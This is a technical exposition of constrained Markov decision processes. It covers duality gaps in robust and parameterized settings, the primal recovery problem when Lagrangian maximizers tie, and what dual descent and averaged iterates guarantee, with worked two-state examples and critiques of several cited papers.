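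For a problem with one binding constraint, a multiplier of 1 and B = 1, the same γ and ε give a corrected bound of 2 · 0.001/0.01² = 20. Returns can't exceed 100 here, so the guarantee permits a loss of a fifth of the maximum, even though the network matches every action probability to within 0.1 percentage points. Reducing the bound to 1 would require ε = 0.00005. Paternain and colleagues describe the loss from parameterization as almost zero, which is right in the limit of small ε, but with a long horizon ε has to be very small.

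The gridworld with the safe and the unsafe bridge illustrates the theorem. The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step outside it. Merging neighboring cells into groups coarsens the parameterization, because the agent has to use the same action probabilities throughout a group. The duality gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

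This agrees with the direction of the theorem but doesn't test its bound. When two cells share their action probabilities, ε is at least 1, because no shared distribution is close to both "always up" and "always down", and the bound on the loss then exceeds the largest possible return. The tighten-then-approximate argument requires a good approximation of only one policy, the optimum of the tightened problem. Merging cells does little harm if this policy acts the same way in all the merged cells, which may be why only the very coarse grids failed outright.

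Larger networks don't always reduce ε. Paternain and colleagues point out that most parameterizations in the literature are not universal, because the network outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. This is typically a Gaussian, which has a single peak. If a car should pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a Gaussian can concentrate on one side or spread over both, including the obstacle, but its distance from the intended distribution stays at about 1 however large the network is. This rarely matters in an unconstrained problem, where a deterministic policy is optimal, but the optimal policy in a constrained problem may have to randomize between two very different actions.

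### Uncertain transition probabilities

A robot may learn in a simulator and then work in a world that behaves slightly differently. A robust CMDP allows for this with an uncertainty set, a set of transition models any of which might be the true one. It replaces each return by its worst case over the set:

Vᵢ(π) = the smallest value of Vᵢ(π, M) over all models M in the set,

where Vᵢ(π, M) is the ordinary return in model M. The agent maximizes the worst-case V₀ while keeping every other worst-case return above its threshold. The minimum is separate for each return, so the worst model for the reward need not be the worst model for the constraint.

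In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues show with a two-state counterexample that this can open a duality gap. The agent starts in state 0. Action a keeps it there, and action b moves it to state 1 with a probability q that is known only to lie between 0.25 and 0.75. From state 1 it always goes back to state 0. The main reward is 1 in state 0, the constraint reward is 1 in state 1, and γ = 0.5. If x is the probability of choosing b in state 0, the returns for a given q are

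V₀ = 4/(2 + qx) and V₁ = 2qx/(2 + qx).

For any single q, these add up to 2, the total discounted time. The best V₀ subject to V₁ ≥ ρ is then 2 − ρ, a straight line, and the gap is zero. In the robust problem, the worst case for V₀ is q = 0.75, because the agent leaves state 0 too often, and the worst case for V₁ is q = 0.25, because it leaves too rarely. This gives

V₀ = 16/(8 + 3x) and V₁ = 2x/(8 + x).

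Solving V₁ = ρ for x and substituting the result into V₀ gives a best worst-case V₀ of (2 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) for thresholds ρ between 0 and 2/9. This curve is convex, so it lies below the line between its endpoints, which correspond to "always a" and "always b". That line, 2 − (27/11)ρ, is the lowest line above the curve.

Take ρ = 1/9. Slater's condition holds, because "always b" has V₁ = 2/9.

| Policy | Worst-case V₀ | Worst-case V₁ |
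|---|---|---|
| Always a (x = 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Always b (x = 1) | 16/11 ≈ 1.455 | 2/9 |
| Best feasible stationary policy (x = 8/17) | 1.7 | 1/9 |
| Fair coin before the episode between "always a" and "always b" | 19/11 ≈ 1.727 | 1/9 |

The primal optimum over stationary policies is 1.7 and the dual optimum is 19/11, so the gap is 3/110, or about 0.027. No other threshold gives a noticeably larger gap in this example.

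Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for ρ = 1, which no policy can reach because V₁ is at most 2/9. Their formula for the primal optimum would require x = 8, which isn't a probability. They also define the gap as the primal value minus the dual value, which can't be positive by weak duality. Their theorem still holds, since feasible thresholds such as 1/9 give a gap of the right sign. The example therefore shows that strong duality can fail, but it doesn't show that the gap is large.

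The zero-gap proof again fails at the step that averages occupancy measures, but for a different reason than with deterministic policies. In any one model, some stationary policy has the average of the occupancy measures of "always a" and "always b", but that policy depends on the model. It has x = 8/19 if q = 0.75 and x = 8/17 if q = 0.25. The agent would need the first value to match the average of V₀ and the second to match the average of V₁, but it has to choose a single x. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) similarly explain in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that the convexity argument fails because the worst transition model changes with the policy.

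Something similar can happen without any uncertainty if the rewards have different discount factors, because each return is then linear in a different occupancy measure. Szepesvári cites Feinberg's theorem that checking feasibility is NP-hard when the constraints have distinct discount factors.

### A claim of strong duality for the robust problem

A year before the counterexample, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that strong duality holds in robust CMDPs under Slater's condition. Both papers take the worst case separately for each return and consider uncertainty sets in which the transition probabilities vary independently for each state-action pair. They differ in the policies the agent may use.

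Zhang and colleagues allow mixture policies, in which the agent draws one deterministic policy at random from a list before each episode and follows it until the episode ends. They define the worst-case return of a mixture as the average of its members' worst-case returns. This definition makes returns linear in the mixture's weights, so the perturbation function is concave and the rest of the zero-gap proof works as before. Ma and colleagues keep the usual class of stationary policies, which may randomize again at every step, and object that Zhang and colleagues obtain strong duality only by redefining the problem.

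The last row of the table shows that the two results are compatible. The fair coin is a mixture policy, and it attains the dual value of 19/11. The two versions of the example differ only in their primal value. They have the same dual value because, for every λ, either "always a" or "always b" maximizes the Lagrangian. In an ordinary CMDP, the choice of policy class would make no difference, since every mixture has the same returns as some stationary policy. In this robust CMDP, an agent that remembers one coin toss does better than any agent without memory.

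Defining a mixture's return as the average of its members' worst cases is conservative, because it allows a different bad model for each policy that the agent might draw, whereas the true model doesn't depend on the draw. The worst case of the average is therefore at least as high as the average of the worst cases, so a mixture that is feasible under the definition is also feasible if one model applies to all episodes. In the counterexample the two values are equal, because q has no effect on "always a".

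Mixtures have a practical drawback. Ganguly and colleagues note that the mixture consists of all the policies learned so far, so the class of policies grows with the number of iterations. If a designer has to deploy a single stationary policy, the relevant optimum is 1.7 and there is a duality gap.

Strong duality also helps less in a robust CMDP than in an ordinary one, because the Lagrangian is not the return of a single robust MDP. It adds separate worst cases for the reward and the constraint. In the counterexample with λ = 1, the combined reward is 1 in both states, so its worst-case return is 2 for every policy. For "always b", however, the two separate worst cases add up to only 16/11 + 2/9, or about 1.68, before subtracting the constant λρ.

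Zhang and colleagues show that, for general uncertainty sets, this rules out the standard approach of repeatedly choosing the best action in each state according to current value estimates. They can maximize the Lagrangian efficiently for one family of sets, called R-contamination, in which each step usually follows the nominal model but may send the agent anywhere with a fixed probability R. They give an algorithm for this family with a convergence guarantee and test it on a car-racing task.

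### Solving the robust problem without the dual

Ma and colleagues respond to the gap with an algorithm that uses no multipliers, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO). It builds on an earlier method, CRPO, which takes a step to improve a violated constraint if there is one and otherwise takes a step to improve the main return. CRPO can oscillate near the boundary of the feasible set and doesn't keep track of the best feasible policy so far. RRPO therefore treats the main return as one more constraint, V₀ ≥ d₀, with a target d₀ that changes during training. At each iteration it estimates all the worst-case returns and does one of three things:

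- If the policy meets every threshold and the target within a tolerance δ, RRPO stores the policy and sets d₀ to its V₀.
- If the policy violates a constraint by more than δ, RRPO takes a policy-gradient step to increase that constraint's return.
- If only V₀ falls short of the target by more than δ, RRPO takes a step to increase V₀.

With exact estimates, the pseudocode in the paper gets stuck after the first case, because the policy has not changed and now meets its target. An implementation needs another rule that raises the target above the current return.

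The paper's theorem guarantees that after T iterations the expected loss in the main return is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c. Here c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, meaning the largest total variation distance between two models' transition probabilities for the same state and action. More training can't remove the term in c, and the tolerance for violating the constraints contains a similar term. In the paper's counterexample c is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees little for the problem that motivates the algorithm. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state often enough under its worst-case model. An earlier version of the paper left c out, and the researchers corrected the proof after a public discussion on the review site OpenReview.

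In experiments on a slippery gridworld and on Mountain Car, a standard control task, RRPO satisfied the constraints better than CRPO under changed dynamics. The CRPO baseline ignored model uncertainty, so these tests show the value of planning for the worst case but provide no evidence about the duality gap. A comparison on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with an energy limit, is more relevant because it includes a robust primal-dual method. RRPO achieved higher reward than that method while staying within the limit. The difference could have causes other than a duality gap, which the experiment doesn't measure. Ma and colleagues also note that a positive gap does not rule out convergence of a primal-dual algorithm.

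Ganguly and colleagues also avoid the dual. In terms of costs, their method minimizes the larger of the main cost divided by a large constant K and the largest constraint violation. If the main cost is at most H, then setting K = 2H/ε keeps the first term at most ε/2, so any larger violation determines the maximum, and the minimizer can't violate a constraint by more than ε. The minimizer's main cost is also no higher than that of the optimal feasible policy, because otherwise that policy would have a smaller maximum.

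Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to reach a policy that is fully feasible and within ε of the optimum. For this bound, the optimal policy itself must satisfy every constraint with a known, positive amount of slack, which is a much stronger condition than Slater's. The condition fails in the counterexample, where the best stationary policy meets the threshold with equality. When the slack is unknown, the bound rises to the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations and allows constraint violations of up to ε. An earlier method by Kitamura and colleagues uses binary search to look for the best achievable main cost, solving a separate problem for each candidate value. On four small test problems, Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm ran about two to six times as fast as this earlier method.

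## Why can a policy that is optimal at the right multiplier break the constraint?

When there is no duality gap, solving the dual problem gives the optimal value P* and an optimal multiplier λ*. The combined reward r₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ* rᵢ usually has many optimal policies, and most of them either violate a constraint or earn less than P*. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for training an agent on this reward and deploying whatever policy results. Getting from the dual solution to a feasible, near-optimal policy is a separate task, called the primal recovery problem.

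### Ties in the two-state example

At λ* = 1, with a threshold of 0, the Lagrangian of the two-state example is

V₀ + V₁ = (1 − 0.75p) + (0.75p − 0.5) = 0.5.

The probability p of going left cancels, so every policy maximizes the Lagrangian:

| Policy | V₀ | V₁ | V₀ + V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (p = 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| p = 1/3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| p = 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always left (p = 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

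Only p = 2/3 is optimal, and nothing in the combined reward favors it.

The multiplier doesn't determine the best p, because problems with different best values of p can have the same multiplier. If the threshold is c instead of 0, the best p is (0.5 + c)/0.75, which is 0.4 for c = −0.2 and 0.8 for c = 0.1. But λ* = 1 for every c strictly between −0.5 and 0.25. The threshold enters the Lagrangian only through the constant −λc, so an agent that trains on the combined reward gets the same rewards in all these problems.

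### Which maximizers are optimal

The multiplier does narrow the search. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of the CMDP is among the Lagrangian maximizers at λ*. To see why, take an optimal policy π*. It is feasible, so the terms λᵢ* (Vᵢ(π*) − cᵢ) are all at least zero, and

P* = V₀(π*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ d(λ*) = P*.

Both inequalities must therefore be equalities. Equality in the second means that π* maximizes the Lagrangian. Equality in the first means that λᵢ* (Vᵢ(π*) − cᵢ) = 0 for every i. This condition is called complementary slackness, and it implies that if a constraint has a positive multiplier, an optimal policy meets it with equality.

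The last step, d(λ*) = P*, is strong duality, and the result can fail without it. In the robust CMDP with threshold 1/9, the best stationary policy meets the threshold exactly, so its Lagrangian is 1.7 for every λ. The Lagrangian's maximum at λ* is 19/11 (about 1.727), so the best stationary policy does not maximize it.

Feasibility and complementary slackness are also enough to identify an optimal policy. Suppose π maximizes the Lagrangian at some λ ≥ 0 and has both properties. Then for any feasible policy π′,

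V₀(π) = L(π, λ) ≥ L(π′, λ) ≥ V₀(π′).

*Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) applies this test to a problem with one constraint, requiring a positive multiplier and a policy that meets the constraint with equality. In the two-state example, feasibility rules out p < 2/3 and complementary slackness rules out p > 2/3.

Even when λ* = 0, a policy that ties for optimal can violate the constraint. If LEFT also gave r₀ = 1, every policy would have V₀ = 1, and the optimal multiplier would be zero because satisfying the constraint would not reduce V₀. Complementary slackness would then hold for every policy, but always going right would still violate the constraint.

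We can check a policy against the two conditions, but an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't impose them when it maximizes the combined reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that finding an optimal policy among the maximizers is, in general, as difficult as solving the CMDP itself. In their monitoring problem, where an agent must divide its time between regions, every policy maximizes the combined reward at λ*.

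### How common ties are

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a CMDP often has only randomized ones. In that case, the maximizers at λ* include both a deterministic policy and a randomized one. Averaging the occupancy measures of these two policies with any weights gives another maximizer, so there are infinitely many.

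In a finite CMDP with one constraint, the two conditions above imply that maximizers tie at all but finitely many of the thresholds that lower the agent's best achievable reward. Suppose λ* > 0 and the maximizer is unique, apart from its choices in states it never visits. Then it must be both deterministic and optimal, so V₁ equals the threshold exactly. A finite CMDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so this can happen at only finitely many thresholds.

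The two exceptional thresholds in the two-state example are −0.5 and 0.25. At c = −0.5, every λ between 0 and 1 minimizes the dual function. For any λ below 1, always going right is the unique maximizer, and it is feasible and optimal, so recovery is trivial. At λ = 1 all policies still tie, so recovery depends on which optimal multiplier the algorithm finds.

### The geometry of ties

For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure. In a finite CMDP, the occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The Lagrangian therefore attains its maximum on a face of this polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or a higher-dimensional face. A stationary policy's occupancy measure lies on this face if, in every state it visits, the policy chooses only among the actions with the highest value under the combined reward.

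The same holds for mixture policies. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows that a mixture of deterministic policies is optimal for a given λ only if every policy it draws is also optimal for that λ. The mixture's value is an average of the values of its policies, so any suboptimal policy would bring it below the maximum.

In the two-state example, the polytope is a single edge with "always right" at one end and "always left" at the other. The maximizing face is the "always right" end for λ < 1, the "always left" end for λ > 1, and the entire edge at λ = 1. As λ increases past 1, V₁ of the maximizer therefore jumps from −0.5 to 0.25, and the threshold of 0 lies between these values.

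*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) reports similar jumps in a scheduling problem where several sensors share a communication link and the constraints limit how often they may transmit. On instances small enough to solve exactly, the transmission frequencies stayed constant over ranges of multiplier values and jumped between them. For one budget, the optimal policy had to randomize.

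These jumps appear as kinks in the dual function d. For each deterministic policy, the Lagrangian is a linear function of λ whose slopes are the policy's slacks, Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ, and d is the maximum of these functions. Where all maximizing policies have the same slack vector, d is differentiable and its gradient is that vector. Where policies with different slacks tie for the maximum, d has a kink. The slopes of the lines (or planes) that touch d from below at the kink are exactly the weighted averages of the tied policies' slacks. Sun and Pappas prove the corresponding statement for minimizing a cost.

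A positive λ* minimizes d if a horizontal line touches the graph there, which means that some average of the slacks is zero. The weights in this average are the weights of an optimal mixture. In the two-state example the slacks are −0.5 and 0.25, and

(1/3)(−0.5) + (2/3)(0.25) = 0.

So an agent that draws "always right" with probability 1/3 and "always left" with probability 2/3 has the same returns as the optimal policy p = 2/3. More generally, if one maximizer misses the threshold by a and another exceeds it by b, a mixture that gives the second weight a/(a + b) meets the threshold exactly. With one constraint, recovery is easy if we can find an exact maximizer on each side of the threshold.

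With m constraints, an optimal mixture needs at most m + 1 deterministic policies. Each policy has a slack vector with m entries, and the slack vector of an optimal policy is an average of those of the tied deterministic policies. Carathéodory's theorem says that any average of points in m dimensions is also an average of at most m + 1 of them. The main return then comes out right automatically, because all maximizers satisfy

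V₀(π) = P* − Σᵢ λᵢ* (Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ).

*The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a sharper result by Feinberg and Rothblum: the m + 1 policies can form a sequence in which each differs from the next in exactly one state. The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure then randomizes in at most m states, which agrees with the result from Altman's book. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves the m + 1 bound for continuous time and very general state spaces.

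Sometimes fewer policies are enough. Sun and Pappas study a problem with K sensors and K + 1 constraints, one on each sensor's transmission frequency and one on the total. At most one sensor transmits at a time, so the total frequency is the sum of the individual frequencies. The slack vectors therefore vary in only K dimensions, and K + 1 policies suffice instead of K + 2.

The bound limits how many policies a mixture needs, but finding them can still be hard. If two actions tie in each of 20 states, there are 2²⁰ deterministic maximizers, about a million, and an ordinary solver returns one of them.

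### A maximizer is not a saddle point

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses uniformly at random, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so "always rock" is a best response. It's still a bad strategy, because Bob can switch to paper and win every round. Alice can prevent Bob from gaining an advantage only by choosing uniformly at random too.

In a CMDP, the agent has Alice's role and the multiplier λ has Bob's. Suppose the agent fixes its policy first, and λ is then chosen to minimize the Lagrangian. If the agent always goes right, the Lagrangian is 1 − 0.5λ, which falls without limit as λ grows. If it always goes left, the Lagrangian is 0.25 + 0.25λ, and its minimum is 0.25, at λ = 0. At p = 2/3, the Lagrangian is 0.5 for every λ.

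A policy forms a saddle point with λ* when it maximizes the Lagrangian at λ* and λ* minimizes the Lagrangian for that policy. The second condition is equivalent to feasibility together with complementary slackness, because the Lagrangian can be lowered by raising the multiplier of a violated constraint or by reducing a positive multiplier on a constraint with positive slack. So a policy that forms a saddle point with λ* is optimal, but one that only maximizes the Lagrangian may not be.

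This guarantee can fail when an algorithm searches only a restricted class of functions. Hong and Tewari (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, study agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They work with the linear program over occupancy measures and give each flow constraint its own multiplier W(s), which at the optimum equals the optimal value of state s. They show that when ν and W are limited to restricted classes, a saddle point may yield a suboptimal policy even if both classes contain the true solution.

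Their example is an unconstrained MDP with γ = 1/2. From the start state, action L leads to states l and r with probability 1/2 each, and action R leads to r with probability 3/4 and to l with probability 1/4. State l gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In r, the agent chooses between L and R again. L leads to a state that gives a reward of 4 per step forever with probability 1/2, and R leads to it with probability 1/4; otherwise the agent gets no reward. Both first actions are optimal, with return 1, as long as the agent chooses L in r.

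A table ν can put all its initial weight on R and all its later weight on l. No policy can produce this table, because R usually leads to r. But if the optimal value function is the only available W, ν has the same Lagrangian value as the true optimum, so ν and W form a saddle point. Since ν puts no weight on r, it doesn't determine what the agent should do there, and Hong and Tewari's extraction rule chooses an action uniformly at random. This lowers the return from 1 to 13/16.

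Their remedy is to assume that the class for W contains the value function of every stationary policy. Let (ν, W) be a saddle point, π the policy extracted from ν, and W_π its value function. Then

(1 − γ)V(π*) = L(ν*, W) ≤ L(ν, W) ≤ L(ν, W_π) = (1 − γ)V(π),

so π is optimal. The first equality holds because ν* satisfies the flow constraints, so their multipliers have no effect. The second inequality is where the assumption comes in, since W_π has to be in the class.

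Under a similar assumption on state-action values, the learned policy is approximately optimal and feasible in the constrained problem, with errors of order 1/√n for n samples. This result also requires Slater's condition and a dataset that covers what an optimal policy does. For the unconstrained problem, Zhan and colleagues had earlier used regularization instead, which raises the number of samples needed for accuracy ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε⁴. The assumption on values is still strong, because the function class must represent the values of all policies, including very bad ones. Hong and Tewari leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

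### When the maximizer is unique

If the Lagrangian at λ* has only one maximizer, that policy is optimal by the inclusion result. Finite CMDPs rarely have this property, but problems with continuous actions can. Suppose an agent picks one number a between 0 and 1, with r₀ = −a², r₁ = a and a threshold of 0.5. The Lagrangian has its maximum at a = λ/2. The optimal multiplier is λ* = 1, which gives the optimal action, a = 0.5.

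A strictly concave objective has the same effect. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) studies a constrained version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is widely used to train language models on people's preferences between answers. The objective is strictly concave in the policy, so the optimal policy is unique. Only the multiplier has to be found, because the maximizer for each multiplier is a Gibbs policy, which reweights the probabilities of a reference policy by an exponential function of the reward.

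One can create this situation in the two-state example by adding a bonus for randomness in state L, τ times the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The unique maximizer is then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(λ − 1)/τ)).

p now rises smoothly with λ instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at λ = 1, and it reaches 2/3 at the new optimal multiplier, λ = 1 + τ ln 2. The dual function no longer has a kink, so its derivative is V₁ of the unique maximizer. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so the policy there is feasible. Lu and colleagues use the general form of this argument. At the minimum of a differentiable dual, every partial derivative is nonnegative, and it is zero wherever the corresponding multiplier is positive. If the derivatives are the maximizer's slacks, these conditions are feasibility and complementary slackness.

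However, a small τ makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. For τ = 0.01, the optimal multiplier is about 1.007. Using λ = 1 instead gives p = 1/2, which misses the threshold by 0.125.

### What the 2019 convergence theorem guarantees

The algorithm of Paternain and colleagues alternates between two steps. It first trains a policy that approximately maximizes the Lagrangian at the current multipliers λₖ. It then lowers each multiplier in proportion to the policy's slack (or raises it if the slack is negative), but never below zero. They prove that after a bounded number K of updates, the dual value d_θ(λ_K) exceeds P* by at most ηB/2 + δ plus a chosen accuracy, and falls short of P* by at most the loss from using parameterized policies. Here η is the step size, B depends on the sizes of the rewards and thresholds, and δ is the error in maximizing the Lagrangian.

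The theorem doesn't bound the return or the constraint violation of the policy that the algorithm holds at step K. In the two-state example these can be far from optimal even when the dual value is almost exact:

| λ_K | d(λ_K) | Maximizer | V₀ | V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.505 | Always right | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1.01 | 0.5025 | Always left | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Moving λ_K closer to 1 shrinks the error in the dual value to zero, but the policy stays just as bad.

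The paper's wording suggests a stronger result. It claims convergence to the optimal solution and states early on that the algorithm yields a locally optimal, feasible solution under mild conditions. The mistake seems to be in the step from values to policies. Paternain and colleagues write that if the duality gap is small, the policies obtained from the dual problem are only slightly suboptimal. In their closing discussion, they warn that the problem can't always be solved, because the dual function can be hard to evaluate and neural networks can't represent every policy, but they don't mention ties there.

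Their experiment with two bridges, in which the agent did learn to take the safe one, was also unlikely to expose the problem. If the agent is essentially choosing between two routes, the optimal policy takes the unsafe bridge the 1% of the time that the constraint allows, so always taking the safe one gives up only 1% of the difference in return. A multiplier slightly above λ* therefore gives a feasible policy that is almost optimal. If the constraint had required the safe bridge only 50% of the time, always taking it would have given up half the difference, and a multiplier slightly below λ* would have made the agent take the unsafe bridge every time.

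The guarantee that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved in 2021 applies to the whole sequence of actions the agent takes while the multipliers keep changing, not to the policy at any single step.

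## What does averaging over the iterates recover?

Algorithms that search for λ* produce a sequence of policies. None of these iterates has to be close to optimal, but the average of their returns approaches P* and the average of their constraint violations approaches zero. To achieve these averages, an agent needs a policy whose return and constraint violations match them, and not every way of averaging policies gives one.

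### Dual descent on the two-state example

Dual descent is the algorithm behind the 2019 convergence theorem. It solves the MDP at the current multipliers λₖ, which gives a policy πₖ, and then updates each multiplier:

λᵢ,ₖ₊₁ = max(0, λᵢ,ₖ − η(Vᵢ(πₖ) − cᵢ)),

where η is the step size. Since the slacks are slopes of the dual function at λₖ, this is a subgradient step, the counterpart of a gradient step for functions with kinks.

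In the two-state example with λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.12, the solver returns "always right" when λ is below 1, and that policy's slack of −0.5 raises λ by 0.06. When λ is above 1, the solver returns "always left", whose slack of 0.25 lowers λ by 0.03.

| Iteration k | λₖ | Policy | V₀ | V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 0 to 0.96 | Always right | 1 | −0.5 |
| 17 | 1.02 | Always left | 0.25 | 0.25 |
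| 18 | 0.99 | Always right | 1 | −0.5 |
| 19 | 1.05 | Always left | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.02 | Always left | 0.25 | 0.25 |

From iteration 17 on, the run cycles through the same three multipliers. Each cycle contains "always right" once and "always left" twice, so the average returns over a cycle are V₀ = 0.5 and V₁ = 0, exactly those of the optimal policy.

The initial climb leaves a small error. After 1,000 iterations, the run has used "always right" 345 times and "always left" 655 times. The average V₁ is −0.00875, and the average V₀ is 0.50875, slightly above P* because the constraint is still violated.

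### Why the averages are near-optimal

The general argument takes only a few lines. With one constraint, write gₖ = V₁(πₖ) − c₁ for the slack, and suppose its absolute value never exceeds B. Replacing a negative number with zero can't increase its square, so

λₖ₊₁² ≤ (λₖ − ηgₖ)² = λₖ² − 2ηλₖgₖ + η²gₖ².

Now add this up over K iterations. The squares cancel except for λ₀², which is zero, and λ_K², which is at least zero. This leaves

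(1/K) Σ λₖgₖ ≤ ηB²/2.

Since πₖ maximizes the Lagrangian at λₖ, weak duality gives V₀(πₖ) + λₖgₖ = d(λₖ) ≥ P*. Averaging over k yields the reward guarantee:

(1/K) Σ V₀(πₖ) ≥ P* − ηB²/2.

For the constraint, the update implies λₖ₊₁ ≥ λₖ − ηgₖ. Adding this up bounds the average violation:

−(1/K) Σ gₖ ≤ λ_K/(ηK).

The second bound is useful only if λ_K stays bounded. Slater's condition ensures this by providing a policy π† that exceeds the threshold by C > 0. The Lagrangian of πₖ is at least that of π†, so λₖgₖ ≥ λₖC − (V₀(πₖ) − V₀(π†)). Once λₖ is larger than the greatest possible difference in V₀ divided by C, the slack gₖ must be positive and the multiplier falls, so it can exceed this level by at most one step, ηB. With η of order 1/√K, both errors are of order 1/√K.

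Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a version for a single long run. The agent satisfies the constraints with probability one, and its long-run average reward is within ηB²/2 of optimal in expectation. They allow several constraints and let B bound each one separately, in which case the argument above gives a bound of mηB²/2 for m constraints, unless B also bounds the Euclidean norm of the whole slack vector.

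Since d(λₖ) is at least D*, the average reward is at least D* − ηB²/2 even when there is a duality gap. If only deterministic policies are allowed in the two-state example, dual descent produces the same iterates as before. Their average reward is still 0.5, although the best feasible deterministic policy achieves 0.25. Averaging recovers the dual optimum, and under strong duality some single stationary policy can match it.

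Many algorithms also cap the multiplier at some value M. The bound λ_K/(ηK) then no longer holds, because violations can continue while λ stays at the cap. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) instead tracks the squared distance between the multiplier and a fixed positive value. When that value is M, the same kind of sum bounds the reward shortfall plus M times the average violation by some small error δ. The shortfall can be negative, but by the supporting line of the perturbation function, an average violation of v raises the reward by at most λ*v. So (M − λ*)v ≤ δ, and the violation is small if M is well above λ*.

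### One gradient step instead of a full solve

Dual descent solves an MDP in every iteration, which is expensive. Primal-dual methods take one policy-gradient step on the Lagrangian before each multiplier update. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the step according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a softmax policy with one parameter per state-action pair, the update becomes

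πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) · exp(η₁Aₖ(s, a)/(1 − γ)).

The advantage Aₖ(s, a) is the combined return from taking a in s and then following πₖ, minus the return from following πₖ throughout. Good actions gain probability gradually.

For rewards between 0 and 1, one constraint, and a policy with slack ξ, they prove that after T updates

average reward shortfall ≤ 4/((1 − γ)²√T), and

average violation ≤ (1/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T).

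Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, but both depend heavily on the horizon. With γ = 0.9, returns can reach 10, and guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most 0.1 takes 16 million updates with exact advantages.

For general policy classes, their violation bound was only of order 1/T^(1/4), plus an approximation error. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) improves this to order 1/√T, again up to an approximation error, and reduces the number of sampled trajectories needed for accuracy ε from order 1/ε⁶ to order 1/ε⁴.

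These are still bounds on averages. In the two-state example, each natural-gradient step adds η₁(λ − 1) to the log-odds of going left, so p keeps rising while λ is above 1, even after p has passed 2/3. With very small steps, p and λ circle around their optimal values without getting closer.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw similar switching when they ran a primal-dual method on their monitoring problem for 400,000 rollouts. After one multiplier crossed the critical value, the policy took about 8,000 rollouts to switch, because it had to relearn what to do. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the temporary violations were larger than they would have been if the policy had switched immediately.

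### What an agent may average

A mixture policy that draws one of the stored iterates uniformly at random for each episode has expected returns exactly equal to the average of the iterates' returns. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) uses such a mixture as the output of dual descent on a CMDP estimated from samples. It adds a small random bonus to the rewards so that, with high probability, every MDP solved has a unique optimal action in each state. The bonus helps control the estimation error, but a mixture is still needed because each iterate is then deterministic.

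Averaging the occupancy measures of the iterates gives the same returns without a draw, because some stationary policy has the averaged measure.

Averaging the action probabilities with equal weights works in the two-state example only because all policies start in L equally often and only the first action matters. It fails when the iterates visit states at different rates, as in the two-step chain, where it halves the return.

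Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose using an "average policy," (1/K) Σ π(λₖ), to recover an optimal policy. They claim that drawing actions from it gives the same long-run behavior as running dual descent. If we read the formula as an average of action probabilities, their own monitoring problem is a counterexample to this claim.

In that problem, an agent moves between a hub R₀ and two regions R₁ and R₂. From the hub it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the hub. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in the hub. Depending on the multipliers, the best policy either returns to the hub whenever it can or goes to one region and stays there. If the returning policy visits both regions equally often, the agent has to use it 2/3 of the time and each staying policy 1/6 of the time to meet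 the requirements on average.

| Quantity averaged | Probability of staying in a region | Time in R₀ | Time in R₁ | Time in R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy measures | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Action probabilities | 1/6 | 5/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 |

Only one policy chooses to stay in R₁, and its share is 1/6, so the averaged probability of staying there is 1/6. The correct probability is 1/2, because that policy accounts for half of all the time spent in R₁. With 1/6, the agent spends too little time in both regions. The claim is right if the agent follows each stored policy it draws for a long stretch before drawing again, but wrong if it draws a new one at every step.

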